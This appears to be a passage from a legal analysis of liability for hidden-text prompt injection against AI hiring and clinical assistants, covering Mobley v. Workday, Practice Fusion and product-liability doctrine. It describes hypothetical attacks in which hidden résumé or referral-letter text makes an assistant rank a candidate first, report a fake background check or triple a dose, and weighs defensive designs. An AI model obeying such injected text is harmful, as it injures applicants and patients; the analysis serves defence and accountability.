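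If an applicant did prove a disparity, the employer would struggle to justify counting invisible text. The employer could hardly argue that detecting it was too expensive, since Zhang and colleagues' main detector cost about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, or roughly $20 for the whole collection.

Automatically rejecting everyone whom a detector flags could exclude applicants who did nothing wrong. About one flag in seven was wrong in the hireEZ study, and Kingery reports that some applicants may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text. Barach warns that false alarms will probably affect some applicants more than others, because unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates an applicant has. If false alarms disproportionately affected a protected group, the rejections could have a disparate impact. Barach recommends giving the AI only the text visible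 on the page, which removes the advantage of hidden text without rejecting anyone for it.

### The manager's own liability

The hiring manager faces much less risk of personal liability than the doctor in the PATIENT example. A patient can sue the doctor personally for malpractice, but most federal appeals courts have held that the main employment discrimination laws make only the employer liable. Those laws define an employer to include its agents, but courts have generally read this as making the company liable for what its managers do, rather than making the managers personally liable.

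They point out that Congress exempted businesses with fewer than 15 employees from the general discrimination law and those with fewer than 20 from the age law. It would be odd to spare a company with ten employees the cost of a lawsuit but let an applicant sue a single manager.

One exception is Section 1981, a separate federal law that allows claims against individuals for intentional race discrimination. Some states go further, and New Jersey can hold a supervisor liable for aiding and abetting an employer's discrimination. But a manager who only trusted a hijacked ranking wouldn't have the intent that Section 1981 requires. The employer could discipline or fire the manager for not checking, so the manager's incentive to be careful comes mostly from the employer.

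### When the new employee hurts someone

People injured by an employee can sue the employer for negligent hiring. They must show that the employer knew, or should have discovered, that the employee was unfit for the job, and that this unfitness led to the injury. A rejected applicant can't use this claim to recover lost salary.

A negligent hiring claim matters most when the employer isn't vicariously liable, for example because an employee's assault had nothing to do with the work. Suppose a home care agency uses an AI assistant to screen applicants. Hidden text in one résumé makes the assistant report a completed background check, so the agency skips its own. The new carer, who has convictions for violence, attacks a client. The client could argue that the agency should not have sent anyone into a private home without checking, especially when the only evidence of a check came from the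 applicant's own document.

Hidden text wouldn't make the agency liable for everything the carer did. If the text had only exaggerated the carer's computer skills and a proper background check had found nothing, the agency would have had no reason to expect an assault. Dishonesty on a résumé is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that someone is violent.

Employers also have to avoid discriminating when they check criminal records. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on this in October 2026, but SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* (2026) points out that federal, state and local hiring laws still matter.

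### What the person who hid the text risks

An employer that discovers the hidden text can reject the candidate or, if it finds out after hiring them, usually fire them. It could also sue for fraud, but would have to prove that the candidate knowingly made a false statement, that the employer relied on it and that it lost money as a result.

A hidden credential that the candidate doesn't have could meet the first requirement. It is less clear whether a hidden command to rank the candidate first would, since it contains no factual claim about them. Hidden keywords may be true if they list skills the candidate has. A candidate who unknowingly used a doctored template would have no intent to deceive. If the new employee does the job adequately, the employer may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

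The rejected applicant might sue the cheating candidate for interfering with a likely job offer. Some states allow such claims when the interference was wrongful in itself, but the applicant would have to show that they would probably have got the job. They would also have to find out about the hidden text, which is unlikely because employers don't show candidates each other's résumés.

Hiding text in a résumé can also reduce what the applicant recovers in a later lawsuit. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the Supreme Court held that misconduct an employer discovers after firing someone doesn't excuse unlawful discrimination but can limit the compensation. Suppose an employer hires the applicant, later fires them because of their race, and finds the hidden text six months after the firing. The former employee sues. If the employer can prove that it would have fired anyone for hiding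 the text, lost pay normally stops on the day of the discovery. At $6,000 a month, the former employee would recover $36,000 in lost pay, even if the case took two years and they were out of work throughout. The court normally wouldn't order reinstatement either.

### Federal enforcement has receded

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, told agencies to give them low priority. The EEOC's earlier guidance on AI in hiring no longer exists, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Littler (2026) reports that the EEOC filed about 97 substantive lawsuits of all kinds in the year to September 2026, which is about as many as the year before and part of a general decline.

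The EEOC is also moving to drop some of the tools for finding disparate impact. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring. These are probably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. In July 2026 the agency voted to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex (Morrissette, 2026, *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*). Losing those reports would make some patterns harder to spot but would not affect the 55-year-old much, since the reports cover neither age nor rejected applicants.

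Private lawsuits remain possible because an executive order can't repeal a statute. Creel and Rynarzewska add that a new administration in 2029 could resume enforcement and act on what employers are doing now. But an applicant usually has to file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days, or 300 in states with their own enforcement agency, so most individual complaints about a hiring decision in 2026 would be too late by 2029.

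The deadline is a particular problem when hidden text caused the rejection. The time generally runs from the day applicants learn they didn't get the job, not the day they learn why. Federal rules require employers to keep applications for only one year in most cases, so the manipulated résumé might be gone before anyone thinks to look for it.

### Rules in four states

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. California regulations in force since October 2025 make it unlawful to use an automated decision system that discriminates against applicants on a protected ground. They also require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, which would give a rejected applicant a much better chance of finding the hidden text.

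New Jersey adopted rules on disparate impact in December 2025. Reed Smith explains that an employer there may be liable for algorithmic discrimination even if another company built the tool and nobody intended to discriminate. That makes it harder for an employer to avoid liability by blaming its vendor, though the two could still argue about who should ultimately pay.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, forbids employers from using AI in a way that subjects people to discrimination. It also bans using zip codes as a stand-in for protected characteristics and requires employers to give notice that they are using AI.

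Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, with duties for developers and users of AI systems that make important decisions, including in hiring. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 and continued to debate changes after that, so employers who rely on summaries of the 2024 version may have outdated information.

These state rules also face federal opposition. In Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, the federal government announced that it would challenge state AI regulations that conflict with its policy of light regulation. The order doesn't cancel any state law by itself, but Reed Smith notes that employers may be able to argue in court that federal law overrides the state rules.

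In California and New Jersey, the rejected applicant could sue under state law and might avoid the federal dispute over whether outside applicants can claim disparate impact based on age. They would still have to connect the rejection to their age. The California, New Jersey and Illinois rules are about discrimination, so an employer whose manipulated ranking hurt applicants of all ages equally would probably not have broken them.

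## Mobley v. Workday: when the vendor answers for hiring decisions

The rejected applicant in the APPLICANT example might prefer to sue the vendor whose assistant produced the ranking. Job applicants are trying this in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California about software that helps thousands of employers screen candidates. The case concerns bias, not hidden text. Judge Rita Lin has ruled that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent, which in law means a person or company that acts on the employer's behalf and under its control. Her rulings so far only settle which claims can continue and who can join them. No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone, and the company denies doing so.

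### Why Derek Mobley sued the vendor

Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and experience in IT support and customer service. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and got none of them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). One job was allegedly at a company where he was already working as a contractor, and had the same requirements as his contract work. Another rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests nobody had read the application.

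Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 and named no employer as a defendant. A single rejection proves little, because an employer with one vacancy turns almost everyone down. The employers that rejected Mobley all used Workday, so suing it let him present the rejections as a pattern. Judge Lin later compared his record to one employer rejecting more than 100 qualified applicants like him. The comparison is generous to Mobley, since each employer had its own preferences, but at that stage she had to assume his allegations were true.

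Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't show how discrimination law applied to a company that wasn't the employer, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley filed a more detailed version the next month.

### The words "any agent"

Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, but most appeals courts don't read this as making individual managers liable. Workday argued that it doesn't make vendors liable either, relying on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), which protects managers from personal liability in California and other western states.

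Lin rejected this in July 2024. She reasoned that if an employer's agent counts as an employer, the ban on discrimination by employers covers the agent too. Appeals courts in other regions had already held outside companies liable when employers handed them work that employers traditionally do themselves. In one case, the company running a retirement plan was liable for using life expectancy tables that gave women lower benefits. Deciding whom to interview is also an employer's traditional work, and Mobley alleged that employers had handed it to Workday. Workday promised on its website to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Lin saw nothing in the statutes to suggest that the answer should change because software did the work.

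She also thought the reasons for protecting managers didn't apply to Workday. It isn't an individual with limited resources, and its customers control it less tightly than an employer controls its staff. At the hearing she asked about a vendor whose product secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. An employer that didn't know this wouldn't be discriminating intentionally. If the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

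Two of Mobley's other theories failed. He argued that Workday was an employment agency, but the law reserves that term for businesses that find workers for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. He also accused Workday of discriminating on purpose. Lin held that knowing about a product's unequal effects isn't the same as intending them, though Mobley could try again if evidence of intent emerged. His disparate impact claim, which doesn't require intent, remained.

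### Does an employer control its vendor?

The statutes don't define "agent". Chang, in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay that the Stanford Law Review published in September 2026, argues that courts should therefore use the word's common-law meaning, which judges have developed in earlier cases. The Supreme Court took that approach to undefined legal terms in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992). The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, another of the American Law Institute's summaries, sets out the test:

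1. The employer shows that it wants the vendor to act for it, for example by signing a contract and uploading job advertisements.
2. The vendor acts on the employer's behalf, here by screening candidates for the employer's jobs.
3. The vendor is subject to the employer's control.
4. The vendor agrees to this or simply does the work.

Control is difficult to establish because an employer can't inspect a vendor's secret algorithm or watch it work. Chang argues that an agent can use its own professional judgment as long as the employer has a right to control it, even if that right is never used. Employers that use Workday can switch features off, change settings, check the results, overrule them or end the contract.

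Changing settings and overruling results look like control over the work. Ending the contract is weaker evidence, because an office can also cancel its electricity contract, and the power company isn't its agent.

Lin's July 2024 order relies on the statutes' wording and the earlier rulings on employers that delegate their work, not on this four-part test. It treats Workday's independence from its customers as a reason to hold the company liable. A higher court that preferred the common-law test might decide that the same independence means Workday isn't an agent.

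### The end of deference to regulators

Workday has also relied on *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* to contest the age claims. In that June 2024 decision, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to regulators' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. Workday argued that a 2017 ruling by the same California court, which allowed job applicants to sue over disparate impact based on age, depended on deference to the EEOC.

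Lin disagreed in March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). She found that the 2017 ruling hadn't depended on deference, and that judges may still follow a regulator's view when they find it persuasive. She also rejected Workday's argument that Congress's failure to pass amendments covering applicants showed that the law didn't cover them. The two appeals courts that had ruled against outside applicants don't bind a judge in California. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing thought the order changed very little (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*).

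The agent theory could face a similar objection, because the EEOC supported it in a 2024 brief and has since withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring. Chang answers that the theory never depended on the EEOC. Under *Loper Bright*, judges must find a statute's best meaning with the ordinary tools of interpretation, which include using a legal term's common-law meaning. Chang is persuasive here, since Lin cites statutes and court decisions in reasoning about agents and doesn't defer to the EEOC.

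The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin, has not decided whether an outside company can be liable as an employer's agent. Workday asked to appeal early, but only on the age question. Lin refused because an appeal in July 2026 would not have brought the case closer to its end, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026). So the Ninth Circuit may not rule on either question for years.

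California law gives applicants another route. The state's October 2025 regulations define an agent as anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including through an automated decision system. Lin let the state claims proceed on 22 June 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Workday had argued that it could be liable only if its customers were, but Lin relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an agent is directly liable for its own acts on an employer's behalf.

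She also held that applicants outside California could sue under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. At a hearing a week earlier, she had called Workday's contrary position "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states (Law360).

### When software is only a tool

Many companies sell software to employers without becoming their agents. Lin's examples were a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40 and an email program that sends the rejections. The employer makes the decision in both cases. She distinguished these from software that helps make that decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

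| What happens | Is the vendor an agent? |
|---|---|
| The employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet | No, according to Lin |
| The software rejects applicants before anyone sees them | Yes, according to Lin, if the applicants prove it |
| The software recommends, and recruiters almost never disagree | Yes, according to Chang |
| The software recommends, and recruiters treat this as one factor among several | No, according to Chang, but Lin's wording may cover it |
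| The employer downloads a free model and runs it without the developer's involvement | No, according to Chang |

The fourth row matters most for human oversight. Chang would look at how recruiters behave, so a vendor could avoid being an agent if recruiters actually made up their own minds. That would give vendors a reason to design products that encourage recruiters to disagree with the results, and to record how often they do. Advertising that a product cuts recruiters' screening time would also be risky, because it could be evidence that they rubber-stamp the results.

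Under Lin's broader wording, careful recruiters protect a vendor less, because recommending candidates already counts as taking part in the decision. Chang also accepts that a recruiter's final say doesn't always protect the vendor. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a biased supervisor's actions can legally cause a dismissal even when someone else makes the final decision. Chang applies the same reasoning to a biased recommendation that a recruiter approves.

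### From one applicant to a nationwide group

In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed other applicants to join Mobley's age claim. Because this is a collective action, they have to sign up, unlike in a class action, which can include everyone who fits the description unless they opt out. The order was preliminary, and its only direct effect was to have applicants sent a notice inviting them to join.

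The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020. For a person to qualify, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the application automatically. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, labels the match between an applicant's skills and the job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin left the two sides to work out which labels count as a recommendation.

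Applicants can seek an order stopping the practice without showing that they would otherwise have got the job. The injury is having to compete on unequal terms because of a discriminatory system. Their qualifications could still matter if they seek damages.

Chang describes 1.1 billion applications as processed. The order is a better source because it quotes Workday directly, and Workday said that 1.1 billion applications "were rejected using Workday" in the relevant period. The figure counts applications, and one person may have sent hundreds. It also isn't limited to applicants over 40 or to applications that the AI scored. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective.

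In September 2026 the applicants also asked Lin to approve a class action, BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer chooses which features to use, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective.

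The job-by-job argument is stronger under Chang's version of the agent theory than under Lin's. If the vendor's liability depends on whether recruiters follow its recommendations, the answer could differ at every employer. Lin's 2025 order treated the system's effect on older applicants as a common question, regardless of how much weight each employer gave to the results.

Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. But a biased tool could also produce this pattern. If it cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 4% to 2%, almost every application would still end in rejection or silence, as it would without the tool. Only data on many applicants' ages and results would reveal the difference.

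Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, applicants could still sue one at a time, but few could afford to. Bussing guessed in March that Workday wanted to narrow the case and then settle it. A settlement would leave the agent theory untested on appeal.

### Bias tests that applicants can't see

Workday told HR Dive in June 2026 that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. The applicants had already asked for the test data, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied their request on 29 May. She held that attorney-client privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers from its opponents, also covered this data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice and the company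 had not given the data to a regulator. Workday had mentioned the testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", but Beeler held that revealing the tests' existence didn't waive the privilege.

The applicants could run their own analysis if they had enough data. But Beeler also held that Workday doesn't control its customers' records about applicants and so doesn't have to produce them. Some customers had told the applicants to ask Workday for the records, and Beeler urged everyone to cooperate. She did order Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools itself and the reports might show what it knew about disparities. In November, Workday argued that the applicants' expert had not analysed age, because the data they had obtained doesn't include it.

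Privilege probably encourages some testing, because a company is more willing to look for bias if its opponents can't use what it finds. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run these tests under their lawyers' direction, and Bussing also recommends involving a lawyer to protect the information.

But the protection gives a vendor a reason to announce that it tests while keeping the results private, because showing them to customers as proof of fairness could weaken the claim that the tests were done to get legal advice. An employer choosing between two products may then have only the vendors' assurances to compare. If Workday wanted to rely on good results at trial, it would normally have to show them to the applicants.

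Vendors might try to protect tests for hidden text in the same way. That should be harder when engineers run the tests to make the product more secure, since the purpose is then mainly commercial. Even if privilege covered a test, it wouldn't excuse the vendor from any duty to warn customers about a weakness the test revealed.

### Suing the vendor over a manipulated ranking

No court has applied the agent theory to a ranking that an applicant manipulated, so applying it to the APPLICANT example means inferring from rulings about bias. On Lin's reasoning, the vendor would probably count as an agent because its assistant evaluates the résumés and recommends an order that the hiring manager relies on. The employer has still given the vendor that job even when hidden text changes the result.

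As an agent, the vendor would be liable for discrimination but not for every bad ranking, so the 55-year-old would still have to connect the rejection to age. Lin's hypothetical about the historically Black college doesn't help much, because it involves a vendor that knew about the secret rule. In this case, only the candidate who cheated knows about the cheating, and that candidate is neither an employer nor an employer's agent.

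The applicant's best argument against the vendor might be statistical. In the earlier invented example, younger applicants hid text more often, and one employer's gap of 30 interviews to 20 was about 1.4 standard deviations, too small to prove much. If 100 employers using the same assistant had the same result, the combined gap would be about 14 standard deviations. Figures from all of a large vendor's customers could therefore prove a disparity that no single employer's figures would. But the calculation assumes an age difference in cheating that nobody has shown, and the argument works only if a court lets the applicants combine the employers' figures.

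If a hidden list of skills fools a simple keyword filter and the employer chose the keywords, the filter's maker resembles the spreadsheet company and probably isn't the employer's agent. A vendor whose assistant weighs the whole résumé is more likely to be an agent, an odd result if its product is harder to fool. The company that supplied the underlying language model is further removed, because it may never have agreed to screen anyone for the employer.

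Applicants who sued Eightfold AI, another recruiting company, in January 2026 relied instead on consumer-report laws, which cover matters such as credit and background checks. Those laws include duties about accuracy, so a claim might not require proof of discrimination. A manipulated ranking is inaccurate, but the false information is about the candidate who cheated, so the 55-year-old might struggle to sue over an error in somebody else's report.

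## Suing the maker in the United States

The best-documented American case of medical software steering doctors towards opioids involved the vendor rather than a hacker. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that gave doctors free electronic records software, admitted in 2020 that it had taken almost $1 million from an opioid maker to build alerts that would increase prescriptions. Prosecutors could use criminal law against the company because it had taken part. In the PATIENT example, the attacker deceives the vendor too, so the patient would have to rely mainly on product liability.

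### The alerts that Practice Fusion sold

Drug companies paid Practice Fusion for alerts that appeared while a doctor had a patient's record open. According to the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, the company and the opioid maker first discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, then dropped that idea and designed alerts to sell more extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion estimated that the alerts would bring the opioid maker 2,777 extra patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the estimate out of the written proposal and explain it in person.

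The contract priced the alerts at $815,100 and a study of past prescribing at $144,600. It also required the project to follow national guidelines and not to encourage use of the client's products.

The alerts began in July 2016. They prompted doctors to record a pain score, question some patients in more detail, and then pick a treatment from a menu. The menu listed long-acting opioids on an equal footing with physical therapy and ordinary painkillers, even for patients who had never taken an opioid. Federal guidelines, which staff at both companies had read, recommended trying other treatments first and, if a patient needed opioids, starting with short-acting ones. In less than five months the alerts appeared during 21 million patient visits. When they ended in spring 2019, they had appeared about 230 million times.

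Doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the treatment menu appeared only for patients with recorded pain, who are more likely to get opioids anyway. But Practice Fusion accepted the government's conclusion that the alerts led to additional prescriptions.

The company agreed to pay $145 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Just over $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeited proceeds. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, including some over 13 other sponsored alerts and false statements made to get the software certified. Prosecutors charged the company with two felonies but agreed to defer prosecution if it met certain conditions, including having an independent body approve any future sponsored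 alert. In 2022 Practice Fusion paid another $200,000 to end a dispute over whether it had kept to that agreement, the Justice Department announced. The opioid maker was Purdue Pharma, which pleaded guilty in November 2020 to conspiring with Practice Fusion, among other crimes.

The Justice Department's announcements mention no charge or penalty against any doctor for following the alerts. Purdue admitted to paying two doctors to prescribe more of its opioids, but the department's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies* treats those payments as a separate scheme. The doctors who followed the alerts might still have lost a malpractice case. Practice Fusion's settlement money went to the federal government and the states, so the case did not test what a patient could have recovered from the company or from a doctor.

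The kickback law that Practice Fusion broke applies only to people who act knowingly and wilfully, which a vendor does not do when its assistant follows hidden text in a referral letter. The doctor's position is more similar in the two cases, because in both the software presents somebody else's choice as neutral clinical help. Practice Fusion's menu also looked ordinary, which is probably why it could run for almost three years.

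### When a stranger tampers with a product

American courts have considered sabotaged medical products before. In 1986 Diane Elsroth died after taking a Tylenol capsule that someone had laced with cyanide. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal court in New York rejected the claim against the manufacturer. The capsules had left the factory safe, and the packaging had three tamper-resistant features. The court accepted that no practical packaging would have stopped a determined poisoner.

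A vendor could make the same argument about a model that resists almost every hijack. The patient would answer that nothing was wrong with the capsule until the poisoner opened it, whereas the assistant already tended to follow instructions in letters when it was sold. A judge might still take the approach in *Elsroth*, where the court compared the packaging with what a manufacturer could reasonably have done and did not require it to be perfect.

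AI companies are already contesting liability for other people's crimes. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. A vendor would find it harder to make this argument about prompt injection because the risk is widely known, which would also make a superseding cause defence difficult.

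### Is an AI assistant a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines these mainly as physical goods. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). If courts treat the assistant as a service, a patient would have to sue the vendor for negligence instead.

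The most important ruling on AI so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A Florida mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had become attached to a chatbot that played a fictional character. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech that the First Amendment protects. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed either point.

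In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman called the distinction between an app's design and its content "completely nonsensical". Goldman argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that intangible things should never count as products. This objection has some force in *Garcia*, where the alleged harm came from long conversations. It has less force in the PATIENT example, because the patient's complaint is that the assistant follows instructions in a letter, and a lawyer could explain that defect without objecting to any idea the assistant expressed.

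The vendor would still point out that the injury came from a sentence recommending a dose. Courts have long protected publishers from strict liability for words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. But the court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product. A dose on a prescribing screen seems closer to the chart than to the encyclopedia.

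*Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a case about ordinary hospital software, also helps the patient. A woman suffered brain damage after surgery when nurses did not monitor her oxygen continuously, though the surgeon had intended them to. Her lawyers blamed the design of the software the surgeon had used to enter the order. A federal appeals court revived the claim against the software's maker, even though professionals had entered the order and carried it out.

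Several pending cases could clarify the law. In February 2026 a California court combined twelve suits against OpenAI, now called the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The suits mainly allege psychological harm, including from replies that reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). They were still in progress at the start of December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son had died. In a separate federal case about a man who killed his mother and himself, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that his ruling was about overlap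 with the state cases; it did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

*Winters v. OpenAI* is closer to medical practice. Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT told him to stay in a recliner and dismissed his dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. In July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism, and doctors said his immobility had probably made it worse, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges several hundred messages of inaccurate, personalised medical advice. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* suggests the suit may be the first to test product liability for a chatbot's health guidance. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued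 Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No court appears to have ruled yet on the main claims in either case.

A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would help the patient in the PATIENT example, though it would not bind courts in other states. None of these suits involves an outsider's hidden instructions or a doctor who approved the chatbot's advice. On causation, OpenAI can point to a user's illness and choices, while the vendor of a hijacked assistant would point to the doctor's signature.

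The patient might also sue the company that supplied the underlying model. In *Garcia*, Conway let the mother proceed against Google as the maker of a component. Under the rule Conway applied, a component maker is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into a product and the combination was defective. A company that only rents out a general-purpose model would argue that the vendor decided to connect it to referral letters. That defence would be much weaker if the model company's engineers had helped build the prescribing feature. Goldman worries that broad liability of this kind would make AI companies stop letting others build on their models.

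### The safer design the patient could point to

Most American courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits. Under the third Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The question resembles the formula from *Carroll Towing*, but it looks at the change in risk. An alternative is worth adopting if its cost is lower than the harm it would prevent, or

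B < (P₁ − P₂) × L

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of injury with the old and new designs, and B includes any loss of usefulness.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 malicious letters a year reach the vendor's hospitals. The current assistant follows the instructions in one of every ten, and doctors and pharmacists fail to catch half of the resulting harmful doses. That causes two injuries a year, a loss of $4 million at $2 million each. A safer design that follows only one letter in a hundred would reduce the loss to $400,000, saving $3.6 million. If the design costs $1 million a year, the patient has a strong case. The vendor has a strong case if the design slows the assistant so much that hospitals lose $10 million worth of staff time. In a real case, the vendor would probably have the best data on both the losses prevented and the costs of the safer design.

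The patient could propose several designs. The table applies each to the tripled dose and to the earlier variation where hidden text makes failing kidneys look stable.

| Safer design | Tripled dose | False kidney summary |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant receives only the text visible on the page | Stops it | Stops it |
| One model extracts facts from the letter, and another model that never sees the letter recommends the dose | Stops a direct command, but a false number could get through | Stops it if the results come straight from the laboratory system |
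| The screen shows the original passage or test result beside each recommendation | Reveals it if the doctor looks | Reveals it if the doctor looks |
| Ordinary software blocks doses above a set limit | Stops it if the limit is low enough for this patient | Doesn't stop it, because the dose is normal |

The second design separates documents from instructions. One model fills in a form with fields for the drug, the dose and the date, and a second model works only from that form. The form has no field for a hidden instruction to triple every dose. But the hidden text might still cause the first model to write 30 mg where the visible letter has 10 mg. The vendor would need to check the form against the letter, which ordinary software could do for a number but not easily for a description of symptoms.

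Showing the source may be easier to explain to a jury. The doctor would see a letter that says 10 mg next to a recommendation for 30 mg. The screen has to show an image of the page, because text extracted by the machine could present the attacker's words as though the referring doctor had written them. The vendor might object that this design only moves the work back to the doctor. The patient could reply that a doctor is more likely to check a dose if it takes three seconds than if it means opening another system and finding the letter.

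A dose limit is probably the easiest of the four for the patient's expert to defend, since hospitals used software to flag unusual doses long before language models existed. Doctronic's co-chief executive cited a similar check when he defended the Utah pilot. A dose limit wouldn't help with the kidney summary unless the software also read the laboratory results.

The vendor's expert could quote David C's opinion that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. That would not end the case, because the patient's proposed design must be reasonable and likely to have prevented this injury, but it doesn't have to stop every attack. A competitor's product that already used such a design would be excellent evidence. If the vendor adopted the design after the overdose, federal courts generally wouldn't let the patient use the change to prove a defect, but they could allow it to rebut a claim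 by the vendor that the design had been impossible.

California is more favourable to patients. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once an injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Patients can instead argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The family in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the coordinated cases, makes this argument about ChatGPT. California courts reserve this consumer expectations test for products that people can judge from everyday experience. Jurors might feel able to say that an assistant shouldn't follow instructions in a letter, but a judge could decide that the problem is too technical for this test.

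The answer also changes if the vendor offered a protection and the hospital declined it. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a school bus backed into a driver at a bus yard. The bus company had declined to buy an optional backup alarm. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable, since the buyer knew about the option and was better placed to judge whether it needed one. The court also required that the product be reasonably safe without the option in some normal uses.

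A vendor that explained its hidden-text scanner to the hospital could cite *Scarangella* if the hospital then switched the scanner off. But the defence applies only if the assistant has a normal use in which it is safe without the scanner. The vendor could plausibly show this for an assistant that summarises notes written inside the hospital, but it would be much harder to show for one sold specifically to read letters from outside.

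Proving that the design caused the injury might be easier in a hijacking case than in most AI cases. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, points out that an opaque model that performs badly may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. In a hijacking case, an expert can run the assistant repeatedly on the original letter and on a copy without the hidden text. If the tripled dose appears repeatedly with the original and never with the copy, the hidden text is fairly clearly the cause. The expert would need the same version of the model and the same settings, so the test could be impossible if the vendor has already replaced the model.

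### Warning the doctor

The patient could also claim that the vendor failed to warn of the danger. For drugs and medical devices, most American courts apply the learned intermediary rule. Under this rule, the maker meets its duty by adequately warning the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risk.

Courts would have to extend the rule to an AI assistant that is not a regulated device. But the reasons for the rule fit the PATIENT example fairly well, because the patient never sees the assistant and the doctor decides whether to follow its advice.

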